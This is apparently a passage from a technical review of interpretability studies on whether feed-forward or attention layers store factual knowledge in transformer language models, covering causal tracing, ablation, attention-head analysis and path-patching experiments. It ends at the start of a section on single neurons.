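If feed-forward layers look up the fact at the last subject token, "le", restoring a clean state from an early block should help only when later feed-forward layers can process it. Restoring a clean state from a higher block should help even without those layers, because the state already contains the fact. Meng and colleagues tested this by severing the feed-forward layers at that token. States from the lowest layers lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of theirs. Severing attention instead produced no such transition.

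The severing result is better evidence for the view than the comparison of 6.6 with 1.6 points, because it shows that feed-forward layers make an early state useful and roughly where they finish doing so. A large restoration effect shows only that a layer's output contains something useful.

However, the corrupted outputs that severing holds in place were computed from a noisy name, so they may push the model towards a wrong answer as well as fail to supply the right one. This interference could account for some of the lost recovery. The test also severs attention only at the last subject token. The heads that deliver "Seattle" to "of" operate at "of", where nothing was frozen, so the result does not rule out that those heads store part of the fact.

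### The localized factual association hypothesis

Meng and colleagues summarized these results in what they call the localized factual association hypothesis. It holds that each feed-forward layer in the middle range takes in a vector that encodes the subject and outputs some of the properties that the model has memorized about it. In this account, these outputs accumulate in the residual stream at the last subject token, and attention in higher layers copies the sum to the end of the prompt.

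It differs from Geva and colleagues' reading in what counts as a key. For Geva and colleagues, each neuron has its own key and value. Meng and colleagues treat the layer's second matrix, W, as a single associative memory that approximately satisfies

W k = v

for every stored pair. Here k is the whole pattern of neuron activity that the subject produces, and v is the vector of its properties. No neuron has to stand for the Space Needle, because thousands of neurons together form its key, and the same neurons can take part in the keys of other subjects.

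They also made a bolder conjecture, that any of the middle feed-forward layers could store any given fact equally well, because earlier work had found that exchanging the order of a transformer's layers barely changed its behaviour. Causal tracing can't test this, since it only shows which layers a model uses for the facts it already has. They instead rewrote one weight matrix with a rank-one edit, but a successful edit may not show where the old fact was stored.

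### Early attention in GPT-J

GPT-J fit the hypothesis less well. In Meng and colleagues' first paper, causal tracing showed that attention in the earliest layers mattered more at the last subject token in GPT-J than in GPT-2 XL. They suggested that attention parameters might store more of the facts in GPT-J. Alternatively, a network with only 28 blocks might have to process the subject's name within a layer or two, which would concentrate the same work in fewer layers.

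Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) followed this up in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, a paper on changing thousands of facts at once. Using 501 facts that GPT-J predicts correctly, they restored states at the last subject token while severing either the attention layers or the feed-forward layers there. Severing attention left the effect of restoring the states almost unchanged. Severing the feed-forward layers made the effect much smaller, though the difference narrowed after layer 8, and the researchers took layers 3 to 8 as the critical range. They concluded that early attention was probably recognizing and assembling the subject's name and did not play an important part in recall.

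The experiment supports the second half of that conclusion more directly than the first. During the restoration, the other tokens of the name are still noisy, so attention at "le" can't collect clean pieces of the name from them, whether or not it is severed. Severing can only remove what attention heads do to the restored vector at "le" itself. If the heads looked up facts there, severing them should have lowered the curve, but it didn't. The idea that early attention assembles names is based on the architecture instead.

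### Memorized idioms

A model may also answer a prompt about the Space Needle by guessing from clues in the wording, without remembering the fact. In *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022) tried to rule this out by using idioms as prompts. An idiom such as "make a mountain out of a molehill" has one correct ending, and only someone who has met the whole phrase is likely to know it. The researchers kept 814 idioms after removing those with fewer than four words, those whose ending several models could predict from a fragment, and those whose ending was close in meaning to another word in the phrase.

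They then followed the predicted word through the layers of two GPT-2 models and two BERT models by applying the output matrix to the hidden vector after each layer. For memorized idioms, the prediction formed in two phases. In the first, the word climbed to the top of the ranking while its probability stayed low (below 0.1 until layer 20 in GPT-2 Large). In the second, later layers raised the probability sharply, to more than 0.6 in all four models. Predictions for ordinary Wikipedia text and for idioms that the model didn't know showed much weaker phases, or none, and ended at a probability of about 0.2.

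Haviv and colleagues tested which phase mattered for recall by zeroing feed-forward neurons in up to three consecutive layers of GPT-2 Medium on 100 memorized idioms. They zeroed either the ten neurons that contributed most to each layer's output or all the others. Zeroing all the others often changed the predicted word in the early layers, but the effect fell steeply over the first ten layers. In the upper layers, the intervention mostly lowered the model's confidence without changing the word.

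This agrees with the view that retrieval happens early and that later layers strengthen the result. The same two phases appeared in 786 factual statements that GPT-2 Medium completed correctly. But the researchers intervened only on feed-forward neurons, so the experiment cannot show whether they matter more than attention. They also ran the intervention only on memorized idioms. Removing the first layer's non-dominant neurons changed every prediction, but without ordinary text for comparison, it's hard to tell whether this layer is special to memory or necessary for processing any text.

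### What the athlete study could not explain

Google DeepMind's simplified model of athlete recall, built from Pythia 2.8B, goes further in isolating feed-forward layers. Attention above the first two blocks does not depend on which athlete is named, so the model's high accuracy is hard to explain unless the five feed-forward layers from 2 to 6 map names to sports.

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain neuron by neuron how the five layers do this, but failed. The simplest hypothesis was that some neurons detect a particular combination of names, such as "Michael" with "Jordan", and write the sport directly. To test this, they compared a neuron's response to Michael Jordan with the response predicted from people who share only one of his names. The neurons that wrote the sport most directly already had a signal for the combination of names in their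 input, so earlier neurons must have done some of the combining.

They next considered a two-stage scheme in which the first few layers convert each name into an arbitrary code, almost perpendicular to the codes of other names, and later layers look up the sport for each code. If the codes were arbitrary, a linear classifier trained on some athletes' vectors should do no better than chance on other athletes until the look-up began. But its accuracy improved steadily through layers 2 to 4, where the coding was supposed to happen. This ruled out a strict version of the scheme, although the researchers thought a looser version might be partly true.

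After six or seven months of full-time work, they recommended treating these layers as a black box that converts a name into a vector of attributes. They suspect that there may be little else to find. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball does not help predict George Brett's sport, so there is no rule for training to exploit, and nothing in training favors a tidy table. They also note that 1,500 athletes are few compared with five layers of about 10,000 neurons each, so the data could not determine what every neuron does.

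The failure is evidence against a version of the key-value reading in which one neuron stores one fact. It doesn't weaken the claim that feed-forward layers recall the sport, because that claim rests on the simplified model. The failure fits Meng and colleagues' whole-layer keys better, but only partly. Under the localized hypothesis, each layer adds properties to a running total, but in Pythia the layers seem to build on one another's output.

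### Ablation in newer models

Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, compared the two kinds of layer in a study whose main aim was to reduce false statements in generated text. They worked with Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B and used trivia questions that each model could already answer. They zeroed the feed-forward outputs in a window of seven consecutive layers and calculated

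score = log P(answer, intact model) − log P(answer, ablated model)

The score peaked at layers 12 to 18 in Llama and Qwen, though less sharply in Qwen, and at layers 20 to 26 in Mistral. The researchers then repeated the procedure with attention layers, and with attention and feed-forward layers together.

| Ablated layers | Factual score | Gap between factual and function words |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 9.588 | 9.851 |
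| Attention | 3.859 | 7.055 |
| Both | 8.437 | 9.815 |

On a natural-log scale, a score of 9.588 means that the answer's probability fell by a factor of nearly 15,000, while 3.859 means a factor of about 47. Damage this large could come from breaking the model in general, so the second column subtracts the effect on function words such as "the" and "of", which need no factual knowledge. Feed-forward layers still score higher on this measure, but the ratio falls from about 2.5 to 1.4. Attention layers are therefore considerably more important for factual words than the first column alone suggests.

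Ablating both kinds of layer together did less damage than ablating the feed-forward layers alone. Ryu and colleagues conclude only that the effects are not additive. One possible reason is that removing both lets the residual stream pass through the seven blocks unchanged, while removing only the feed-forward layers gives attention inputs unlike those it was trained on. In that case, part of the score of 9.588 comes from how attention processes those unfamiliar inputs, not from missing facts.

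The study supports a large role for feed-forward layers in factual answers, but it tests only part of the localized hypothesis. The researchers left out layers 0 to 7 because they considered them mainly responsible for general linguistic processing. This excluded most of the layers that mattered in GPT-J and all of those that mattered in Pythia. They also did not single out the last subject token. In the models' own incorrect answers, they found that unusually high scores were more common for false words than for true ones. The layers they tested evidently help produce specific content whether or not it is correct, which is a broader function than retrieving stored facts.

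### Drug classes in Llama-3.1-8B

In *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), Khwaja, Chen and colleagues came closer to repeating the original tracing experiment. They asked Llama-3.1-8B and OpenBioLLM-8B, a related model trained further on biomedical text, which of two compounds belongs to a given drug class. In one example, the class is "vasoconstrictor agents" and the choices are ergotamine and araldite. For the corrupted prompt, they changed the class to "bronchoconstrictor agents", which made the other choice correct.

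Restoring the output of a single feed-forward layer had little effect, as in GPT-2 XL. But when Khwaja and colleagues restored a window of about ten layers, early feed-forward layers had a strong effect at the tokens that name the drug class. The average maximum was 0.76 at those tokens and 0.80 at the last token of the prompt, on a scale where 0 is the corrupted result and 1 is the clean one. The early feed-forward effect therefore also appears in a newer model, on a specialized subject and with a different method of corruption.

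The position does not carry over, since the strongest effects came from tokens in the middle of the class name and were much larger than those at its last token. Khwaja and colleagues suggest that models may represent drug classes through a different circuit from the one they use for other facts. A simpler explanation, at least for the example above, is that both class names end in "agents" and the informative part comes earlier. That would make them similar to Windows Media Player, where the first word was decisive.

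They also trained linear classifiers on the model's internal vectors to distinguish opposing drug classes. The classifiers did much better on the sum of the vectors across a class name than on single tokens, which the researchers take as evidence that the model distributes the meaning over the name. But the classifiers already got the best possible result from the summed vectors before the first block, when the vectors contained only token embeddings. A classifier can separate "agonists" from "antagonists" by the tokens alone, so the study's evidence for feed-forward recall comes from the patching.

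## The case that attention layers also hold and extract facts

Causal tracing showed that the answer first becomes available at the last subject token, but not how the model extracts it and moves it to the end of the prompt. Geva and colleagues studied these steps in a 2023 paper. They concluded that attention layers usually extract the right fact from the subject's vector, and that the heads involved often store the link between subject and answer in their own weights.

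"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" tests GPT-2 XL on 1,209 factual prompts and GPT-J on 1,199, all of which the model being tested completes correctly. One prompt is "Beats Music is owned by", which should continue with "Apple". According to the paper, the model first adds information about the subject to the subject's vector, then information about the relation reaches the last position, and finally attention extracts the attribute.

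### Enrichment of the subject

To see what the vector at the last subject token contains, the researchers multiplied it by the model's final matrix, as if the model were about to predict a token there, and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. They then collected Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject and removed common words and short fragments, which left about 1,100 candidate tokens per subject. The attributes rate is the share of the 50 tokens that are among these candidates.

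At the last subject token, the rate climbed through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the rate at other positions. Before the first layer, the average of the subject's token embeddings had a rate of only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J. For "Iron Man", the top tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark".

The measure counts related words, which is looser than counting facts. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the top tokens included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

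Geva and colleagues then used zero ablation at this position to see which kind of layer adds the related words. Zeroing ten consecutive early feed-forward layers reduced the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL by about 88% on average, while zeroing attention layers reduced it by less than 30%. The zeros themselves may have caused some of the 88% reduction by disrupting the model, but the gap between the two kinds of layer is wide. The paper agrees with Meng and colleagues about this first step, except that it attributes a larger role to the earliest feed-forward layers.

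### Arrival of the relation, then of the subject

The second experiment used attention knockout. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject tokens lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%, with the largest drops in the middle and upper layers. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by as much as 35% to 45%, with the largest drops in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject. The order was the same whether the sentence began with the subject or mentioned it later.

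The 60% figure overstates how much depends on the subject. GPT-style models rely heavily on the first position of a prompt, whatever token is there, and the subject comes first in many of these prompts. With the first position left visible, the largest drop from blocking the subject was 40%.

The last token of the subject's name mattered more than the rest of the name. The model usually kept its prediction when the last position could attend to that token but not the rest of the name. When it could attend to only an earlier part of the name, the probability of the prediction typically fell by 50% to 100%.

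### Extraction of the attribute

By this stage the last position has received the relation, and the subject's vector contains many attributes. To find out what moves from the subject's position to the last one, Geva and colleagues multiplied each attention layer's output at the last position by the final matrix. They counted an extraction event whenever the top token was the model's eventual answer. The extraction rate is the share of prompts with an extraction event in at least one layer.

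| | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Feed-forward layers | 31.3% | 41% |
| Attention, with the subject tokens blocked | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Attention, with the other tokens blocked | 31.5% | 45.6% |

In some prompts where a feed-forward layer produced the answer, an attention layer had already produced it, and in others no attention layer ever did. Both kinds of layer can therefore put the answer into the last position's vector, but attention does so more often. This happened in the same upper layers where blocking the subject did the most damage.

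Extraction also depended on the enrichment step. When the researchers replaced the current subject vectors fed to the attention layers with ones from an early block, the extraction rate fell by up to half. In many cases, the attention heads evidently can't extract the answer from the subject's name without the information that the feed-forward layers add.

### Selecting a fact and storing one

Geva and colleagues also tested whether attention simply copies the answer from the subject's vector, which would be consistent with all the findings above. They ranked the answer among roughly 50,000 tokens. Its average rank was 999.5 in the subject's vector before each extraction event, and it ranked first in the attention layer's output. Copying the vector unchanged would have left the answer near rank 1,000, so the heads must transform the vector.

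The size of the jump is less certain than the average suggests. Nine answers at rank 5 and one at rank 9,950 would also average 999.5. The researchers also acknowledge that the final matrix is an imperfect way to read a vector from the middle of the network. The subject's vector could clearly encode "Seattle" in a form that only a later head converts into an output token.

A larger problem is that transforming a vector doesn't require knowing the fact. Take a head that reports the city of a landmark. Its combined value and output matrix, W, could take either of two forms:

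selecting: W = sum over cities of (output vector of the city) × (internal code for the city)ᵀ

storing: W = sum over landmarks of (output vector of its city) × (vector for the landmark)ᵀ

In the first form, feed-forward layers have already written a code for Seattle into the vector at "le", next to codes for the Space Needle's height and opening date. The head converts only the city code, turning it into the token "Seattle". Its matrix needs one entry per city, which all the city's landmarks share. In the second form, the head maps a code for the Space Needle itself to the city, so its matrix needs one entry per landmark. Either matrix would raise "Seattle" from rank 1,000 to rank 1, so the rank result is good evidence against plain copying but doesn't show which form the head uses.

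Nichani and colleagues showed that the number of facts attention matrices can store grows nearly in proportion to their parameter count, as it does for a feed-forward layer. So we can't use capacity to determine which layers hold facts either.

### Facts in the weights of attention heads

Examining a head's weights comes closer to testing whether it stores facts. Geva and colleagues multiplied a head's combined matrix by the embedding matrix on both sides. This produced a table, with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, of what the head would write if it read a bare token embedding. For each extraction event, they looked up the subject's tokens in these tables and checked whether the answer was among the ten highest-scoring entries.

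They found a head with the right pair for 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL the pairs were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. Seven heads each extracted the answer for at least a tenth of the prompts, and their tables contained hundreds of associations, such as "Korean" with "Seoul" and "Helsinki" with "Finnish".

The input here is a bare embedding, so no feed-forward layer could have added the answer, which makes this the paper's best evidence that attention stores something. But that something may be cruder than a fact about the subject. One head links "iPod" to "Apple", which is a fact. Another links "van" to "Amsterdam", and this counted as a match for the theologian Philippus van Limborch, although any Dutch-looking name would have produced it. The method also examines one token at a time, so it could hardly find the Space Needle's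 city in a head's weights, because none of the name's three tokens identifies the building by itself. The true share could be higher or lower than 30%, and counting matches for mismatched subjects and answers would help narrow it down.

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, turned the same idea into a method that can be checked by intervention. They took 20 relations, such as country to capital or verb to past tense, and scored every head in six models by the share of known pairs that appeared near the top of its table. A head counted as implementing a relation if its score reached 15%. They then asked the model questions that need the relation while zeroing the highest-scoring heads, up to 150 of them in most models. As controls, they removed equal numbers of random heads and also tested the model on tasks that used other relations.

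| Accuracy of Pythia 12B | Country to capital | Country to language | Object to broader category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Relation's heads removed | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| Random heads removed | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Control tasks, intact | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Control tasks, relation's heads removed | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Removing the capital heads destroyed the model's ability to recall capitals but did not affect its performance on the control tasks. The researchers had predicted this unusually specific damage from the weights, without running the model. In Llama-3.1 the drops were often smaller, though for 9 of 11 relations they still exceeded both the random and the control baselines.

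Removing the head doesn't by itself show whether it stores capitals or only delivers them. The argument for storage relies on two findings together, that the head's weights map "France" to "Paris" without help and that the model fails without those weights. Even so, the embedding of "France" may already contain some information about "Paris", which the head would only extract. In the 2023 paper, the best single token of a subject's name had an attributes rate of 19.3% in GPT-2 XL before any layer had run.

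The method also did less well on the kind of fact most like the Space Needle's location. In Llama-3.1 8B, the score computed from a head's weights correlated with the head's actual output at 0.85 for countries and capitals, but at only about 0.46 for companies and their products. There are about two hundred countries, and nearly all their names are common in the training text. Attention weights seem well suited to holding small sets of frequently used facts, but the evidence that they hold long lists of rarer facts is much weaker.

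### Answers that add up from several sources

In the three-step account, the relation reaches the last position first and then acts as a query that picks the right attribute out of the subject's vector. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) examined individual heads and found that many do not select the requested fact. Instead, the model often reaches the right answer because several partial answers overlap on it.

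They worked mainly with Pythia 2.8B and measured how much each head contributed directly to the scores of possible answers. Because a head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it reads, they could also split each contribution into a part from the subject's tokens and a part from the relation's tokens. They sorted the components into four groups.

- Subject heads get at least ten times as much of their support for the answer from the subject as from the relation. They write facts about the subject.
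- Relation heads have the opposite ratio. They write many possible answers of the right type, whatever the subject is.
- Mixed heads draw on both.
- Feed-forward layers at the last position mostly raise many answers of the right type, as relation heads do.

For the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", subject heads raise the scores of "Italy" and "Rome", which are both associated with the Colosseum. Relation heads raise the scores of "Italy", "Spain" and other countries. If each group adds 2 points to every token it promotes, "Rome" and "Spain" get 2 points each and "Italy" gets 4. Neither group could answer the question alone, because the subject heads don't respond to the request for a country and the relation heads don't respond to which building is named. Tokens promoted by only one group also ranked high in the model's actual output, where "Italy" came first, "Albania" second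 and "Rome" third.

The clearest evidence that subject heads extract facts regardless of the question is that they extract irrelevant ones. One head promotes "basketball" when the subject is Michael Jordan, even if the prompt asks which country Jordan is from. Chughtai and colleagues found only a few heads whose attention to the subject depended on the relation in an interpretable way, and all of them dealt with countries. So in Pythia 2.8B, the relation in the prompt does affect how some heads attend to the subject, but this seems to play a small part in selecting facts.

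To test whether the outputs of relation heads depend on the subject, the researchers replaced those of the top five with ones from a prompt about someone else. On average, this didn't make the model worse at naming the sport. The result held only partly in Pythia 6.9B, where one head attended only to the relation's tokens but still favoured basketball for Jordan and soccer for David Beckham. It stopped doing so when the researchers blocked the relation's tokens from attending to the subject, so some information about the player must have reached the word "sport" before the head attended to it.

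Across the dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the right answer's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and feed-forward layers 30%. These shares leave out several components that lowered the score. The researchers also cut each group's direct path to the output, which limits how much later layers can compensate, and measured how much the model's loss rose.

| Rise in loss after cutting the direct path | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | Feed-forward layers |
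|---|---|---|---|---|
| "plays the sport of" | 17% | 254% | 346% | 483% |
| "is in the country of" | 250% | 710% | 375% | 207% |
| "has the primary macronutrient of" | 191% | 11% | 69% | 189% |

Every group matters for some relation, but their order changes from row to row, so the overall shares depend on the mix of questions in the dataset. The dataset has only 106 prompts on ten relations, and the cut-off ratio of ten is somewhat arbitrary, as the researchers say. More importantly for the dispute over storage, the figures cover only what each component writes directly into the final scores. They therefore leave out the indirect contribution of feed-forward layers that enriched the subject's vector at an earlier position, before a subject head read from it.

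The behaviour of the subject heads suggests that this missing credit is large. One head, applied to the enriched vectors of different athletes, produced "basketball" for Jordan, "soccer" for Beckham and "tennis" for Roger Federer. For Stephen Hawking it produced no sport, and for the Colosseum its top result was "fight". A head that stored a list of athletes would probably not respond to an amphitheatre. The head looks much more like the selecting matrix, which converts whatever a vector contains about sport and contests into a word. This fits Google DeepMind's finding, also in Pythia 2.8B, that early feed-forward layers look up an athlete's sport.

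### Passing an argument to a function

In a third account, the model looks up the fact at the end of the prompt. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick noticed in 2023 that when a model names the capital of France, "France" first becomes the most likely token at the last position, and "Paris" overtakes it a few layers later. They compared this to a program calling the function get_capital(X) with "France" as its argument.

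Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for the components that carry out each part of factual recall. Most of the detail comes from GPT-2 small, which has 12 blocks of 12 heads, and from 225 prompts made by combining 15 countries with 15 wordings. Patching identified two heads, one in layer 9 and one in layer 10, that attend to the country and copy its name to the last position. The feed-forward layer in layer 9 then amplifies the output of the layer 9 head. In layer 10, the country still ranked above the capital after the attention layer had run, and the feed-forward layer's output then moved the capital ahead.

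In this account, attention moves the subject and a feed-forward layer then supplies the answer. Meng and colleagues' hypothesis gives the two components similar roles, but in the reverse order and at a different position. The division isn't clean, because the weights of the layer 9 head also map countries to capitals, and they yield some correct capitals even from bare embeddings. Lv and colleagues call this a partial application of the function inside the head.

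The feed-forward layer also seems to add a general shift from country to capital rather than look up each capital separately. The researchers approximated its output as a weighted sum of the heads' outputs plus one constant vector. Within the plane defined by the output vectors of a country and its capital, the constant pointed almost exactly from the country to the capital, with a cosine similarity of 0.946. That figure overstates the match, because projecting onto a plane discards most of the vector. If a single constant does this for every country, it can't contain a separate entry for France. It would work because the output vectors of capitals all lie in roughly the same direction from those of their countries, so the pairing of France with Paris would come partly from the vocabulary matrix. This mechanism is plausible for capitals but harder to imagine for facts such as who owns Beats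 Music.

The same experiment shows that the extraction rate can miss a layer's contribution. When Lv and colleagues multiplied the layer 10 feed-forward output by the final matrix, both the country and the capital had a probability of about zero, yet adding that output to the residual stream changed which of them was ahead. The extraction criterion would count this layer as having done nothing, so the 31.3% for feed-forward layers in GPT-2 XL and the 68.2% for attention layers may both be undercounts.

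Results from newer models support a version of the argument-and-function account. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to list three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor, and kept only the cases where all three answers were right. In the middle layers, attention at the last position mainly promoted the subject's name and gave the answers a small boost, clearest for cities. The feed-forward layers then promoted all the possible answers much more strongly. When the researchers blocked the last position from attending to the subject, the feed-forward layers promoted the answers less, so they use the information that attention supplies.

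This counts against the view that attention does most of the extracting, at least for questions with several right answers. It doesn't show where the facts are stored, because the vector that attention brings from the subject may already contain the cities in a form that the final matrix can't decode. Yan and Jia warn that it's hard to distinguish a layer that recalls an answer from a layer that amplifies one already in the stream. Their warning applies equally to the heads in the other studies.

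### Editing and training with facts in attention weights

If attention stores part of a fact, an edit that changes only feed-forward weights should leave part of the old fact in the model. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Knowledge Updates*, built an editing method on this premise. It treats the output matrix of an attention layer as an associative memory, as earlier methods treat the second feed-forward matrix, and edits both matrices. A parameter α sets the share of the change that goes to attention. The researchers used patching results to set α to 0.3 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.1 for Mistral-7B.

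The gains over editing feed-forward layers alone were small. After 100 simultaneous edits to Mistral-7B, the new answer appeared 92.70% of the time, compared with 91.66% for MEMIT, the mass-editing method of Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues. After 500 edits, the figures were 86.15% and 83.58%. Giving attention a much larger share made the edits less successful. Liu and colleagues' choice of α also treats everything that patching an attention layer measures as storage, although this includes how much the layer helps to assemble the name and move information.

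Other papers have targeted attention for similar reasons. *Mass-Editing Memory with Attention in Transformers* (2025) adjusts attention heads as well as feed-forward layers, and cites the 2023 extraction results as a reason. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) recommends that editors of Qwen-based models target attention more than feed-forward layers, because knocking out early attention in those models damages recall so much. By contrast, *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) regards results from probing and editing feed-forward layers as strong evidence that they are a site of factual storage, though this does not rule out other sites.

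Small models trained on artificial facts offer a more controlled comparison. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) places a feed-forward layer that already contains a set of facts in a transformer, and uses an accuracy measure to test whether the transformer uses this store or memorizes the facts in its attention weights. After four changes to the standard design, the model relied on the feed-forward store, with a score above 99%. One change fixed attention's value and output matrices at the identity, so that attention could move vectors between positions but not transform them.

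## The case that a fact has no single location

Both views so far rest on the idea that a model keeps a fact in one place, which Hochman and colleagues question. If they are right, no layer of either type holds "Seattle" alone, so asking which type holds it is partly the wrong question.

### Finding the blocks a fact needs

Hochman and colleagues tested LLaMA 3.1 8B, which has 32 blocks, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36, on 2,000 factual prompts each. The models answered all of them correctly with a single token. One example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which should continue with "German". The search for the blocks that have to process the name runs as follows:

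1. The researchers copy the vectors at "Angela Merkel" from one block into all the higher ones, so that no later block can change them. They call this locking. The earliest block at which the model still answers "German" is where processing of the name can stop. In their example it is block 9.
2. To test whether the model needs the blocks before that point, they send the output of one chosen block straight into the next chosen block. The blocks in between receive vectors from the same sentence about Bill Gates, for which the answer is "English".
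3. They search greedily, which means taking the longest jump that works at each step. Jumping from the embeddings to block 5 gives "English", but jumping to block 4 gives "German", so block 4 goes on the path. From there the search jumps to block 8, and it continues until locking the latest output is enough for the right answer.
4. They repeat the search without the upper limit from the first step, so that a path can also run through later blocks.

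The vectors from the Gates sentence make the test stricter, because later tokens can attend to the name in every block, and in the skipped blocks its vectors now represent the wrong person. If the model still answers "German", the information must have come through the blocks on the path.

| Average over prompts | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Block where the main path ends | 4.61 | 7.97 |
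| Steps on the main path, counting the embedding | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Size of the gaps, in blocks | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Main paths that skip at least one block | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Block where the alternative path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Steps on the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Size of the gaps in the alternative path | 6.46 | 10.4 |

In both models, one block was rarely enough, but the evidence that paths skip blocks is less consistent. Two-thirds of LLaMA's main paths ran through the first few blocks in order. That resembles the band of feed-forward layers that Meng and colleagues found, or the five consecutive layers that look up an athlete's sport in Pythia. The LLaMA results are therefore evidence against a fact being stored in a single layer, though it could still be stored in a single group of neighboring layers.

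### How independent the second path is

About four in five prompts had an alternative path, meaning any path not identical to the main one, so the two can share blocks. For about a third of the prompts, joining the beginning of the main path to the end of the alternative also gave the right answer.

The position of the alternative path depends partly on the method, because a search that always takes the longest jump tends towards late blocks unless something stops it. When Hochman and colleagues replaced the Gates vectors in the skipped blocks with the latest Merkel vectors, the main paths hardly changed, but the alternative paths ended about three or four blocks later and stayed almost the same length. So the number of blocks that have to process a name seems fairly stable, even though their depth in the alternative path varies.

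It's also unclear whether the model ever uses the second path without an intervention. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that the path may be a leftover from training. Related studies of self-repair test whether other components take over when one fails.

Another of their tests is stronger evidence that recall is spread out. They took the finished vector from the end of the main path and gave it to all the higher blocks, while the lower ones held the Gates vectors. LLaMA failed to give the right answer for 44.5% of main paths, and Qwen failed for 56.05%. In these cases, later tokens must also have depended on something from the name at an earlier stage. This is hard to reconcile with a single transfer of a finished fact from the subject to the end of the prompt.

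In about 15% of all paths, later tokens needed correct information from the name as early as the first block. The model could hardly have looked up Merkel's language by then. It may have copied part of the name forward and done some of the look-up at the later tokens, much as GPT-2 small moves a country's name to the last position before naming the capital.

### What whole-block patching leaves open

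Each step on these paths is a whole block, so a path of five blocks could be five feed-forward look-ups with no contribution from attention, or several steps in which attention contributes most of the effect. The method can't distinguish these cases, so it can't settle the dispute between the other two views.

Some steps may not be look-ups. The researchers patched all the tokens of a name at once, so some of the early blocks may have been combining "Angela" with "Merkel". They checked whether the full name was recoverable along the way by inserting vectors from the path into a prompt designed to make the model spell it out. The model produced the name for only 12.9% of main paths in LLaMA and 9.1% in Qwen. It may not need a separate step to identify the person, but a failure to read out the name is weak evidence that the name is absent.

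### Several sets of neurons for one fact

Experiments on individual neurons and heads can distinguish the roles of attention and feed-forward layers. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) introduced the term "degenerate knowledge neurons" for distinct sets of feed-forward neurons that store the same fact. The word "degenerate" comes from biology, where it describes parts that can do the same job but also have jobs of their own.

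Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, grouped such neurons by the strength of their connections and kept only the groups that could express a fact on their own. In GPT-2, suppressing some of a fact's groups lowered the probability of the answer by an average of 9.32%, while suppressing all of them lowered it by 55.60%. With groups from k-means, a standard clustering method, the figures were 34.42% and 38.86%, so the contrast depends on the grouping method. It also depends on having kept only groups that could express the fact on their own, so the result shows that such groups exist in GPT-2's feed-forward layers, but not how common they are.

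The relevant neurons can also change with the form of the question. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) asked models for the same fact as an open question, a fill-in-the-blank prompt, a multiple-choice question or a true-or-false statement. For each combination of fact and format, they trained a mask to select a small set of feed-forward neurons and attention heads. Removing the set should destroy the answer, and restoring its clean outputs on a prompt without the subject should bring the answer back. Neither intervention should affect other facts in that format or the same fact in other formats.

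The researchers found such sets in four models. In OLMo-2-7B, on questions about countries' official languages, removing a set lowered accuracy on its own fact and format by 29% to 89%, and on everything else by at most 8%. They had initially forced the sets for different formats to be disjoint. When they dropped that rule, the sets still shared only about 5% of their neurons and less than 1% of their heads.

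This spread differs from the spare paths. Removing one set often did a lot of damage, so the model evidently does not switch to the set for another format when it has to answer directly, as it could if the sets were interchangeable copies. The damage was smaller when the model could reason in writing first. In Gemma-2-9B, on questions about the countries of landmarks, removing a set lowered accuracy by 20% to 72% on direct answers but by only 12% to 30% after written reasoning.

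Behaviour during training fits this account. If all formats drew on one store, a model that knows a fact in one format should produce it in any other format it has learned to handle. In OLMo-3-7B, this prediction failed for 47.9% of the combinations that Elhelo and colleagues could test.

A trained mask can find effects that have little to do with storage, because some combination of the hundreds of thousands of neurons may happen to push the model off one answer. The researchers tested the masks on new wordings and on facts not used in training, which makes a pure accident unlikely. They acknowledge that this doesn't show that the selected neurons contain the whole fact.

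The masks for Gemma-2-9B selected no attention heads, but the training objective may partly explain this apparent support for feed-forward storage. The objective penalized the share of heads and the share of neurons separately. Because there are at least a hundred times as many neurons as heads, selecting one head raised the penalty as much as selecting a hundred or more neurons. In the two OLMo-2 models, the masks selected both heads and neurons.

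### Single neurons for single names

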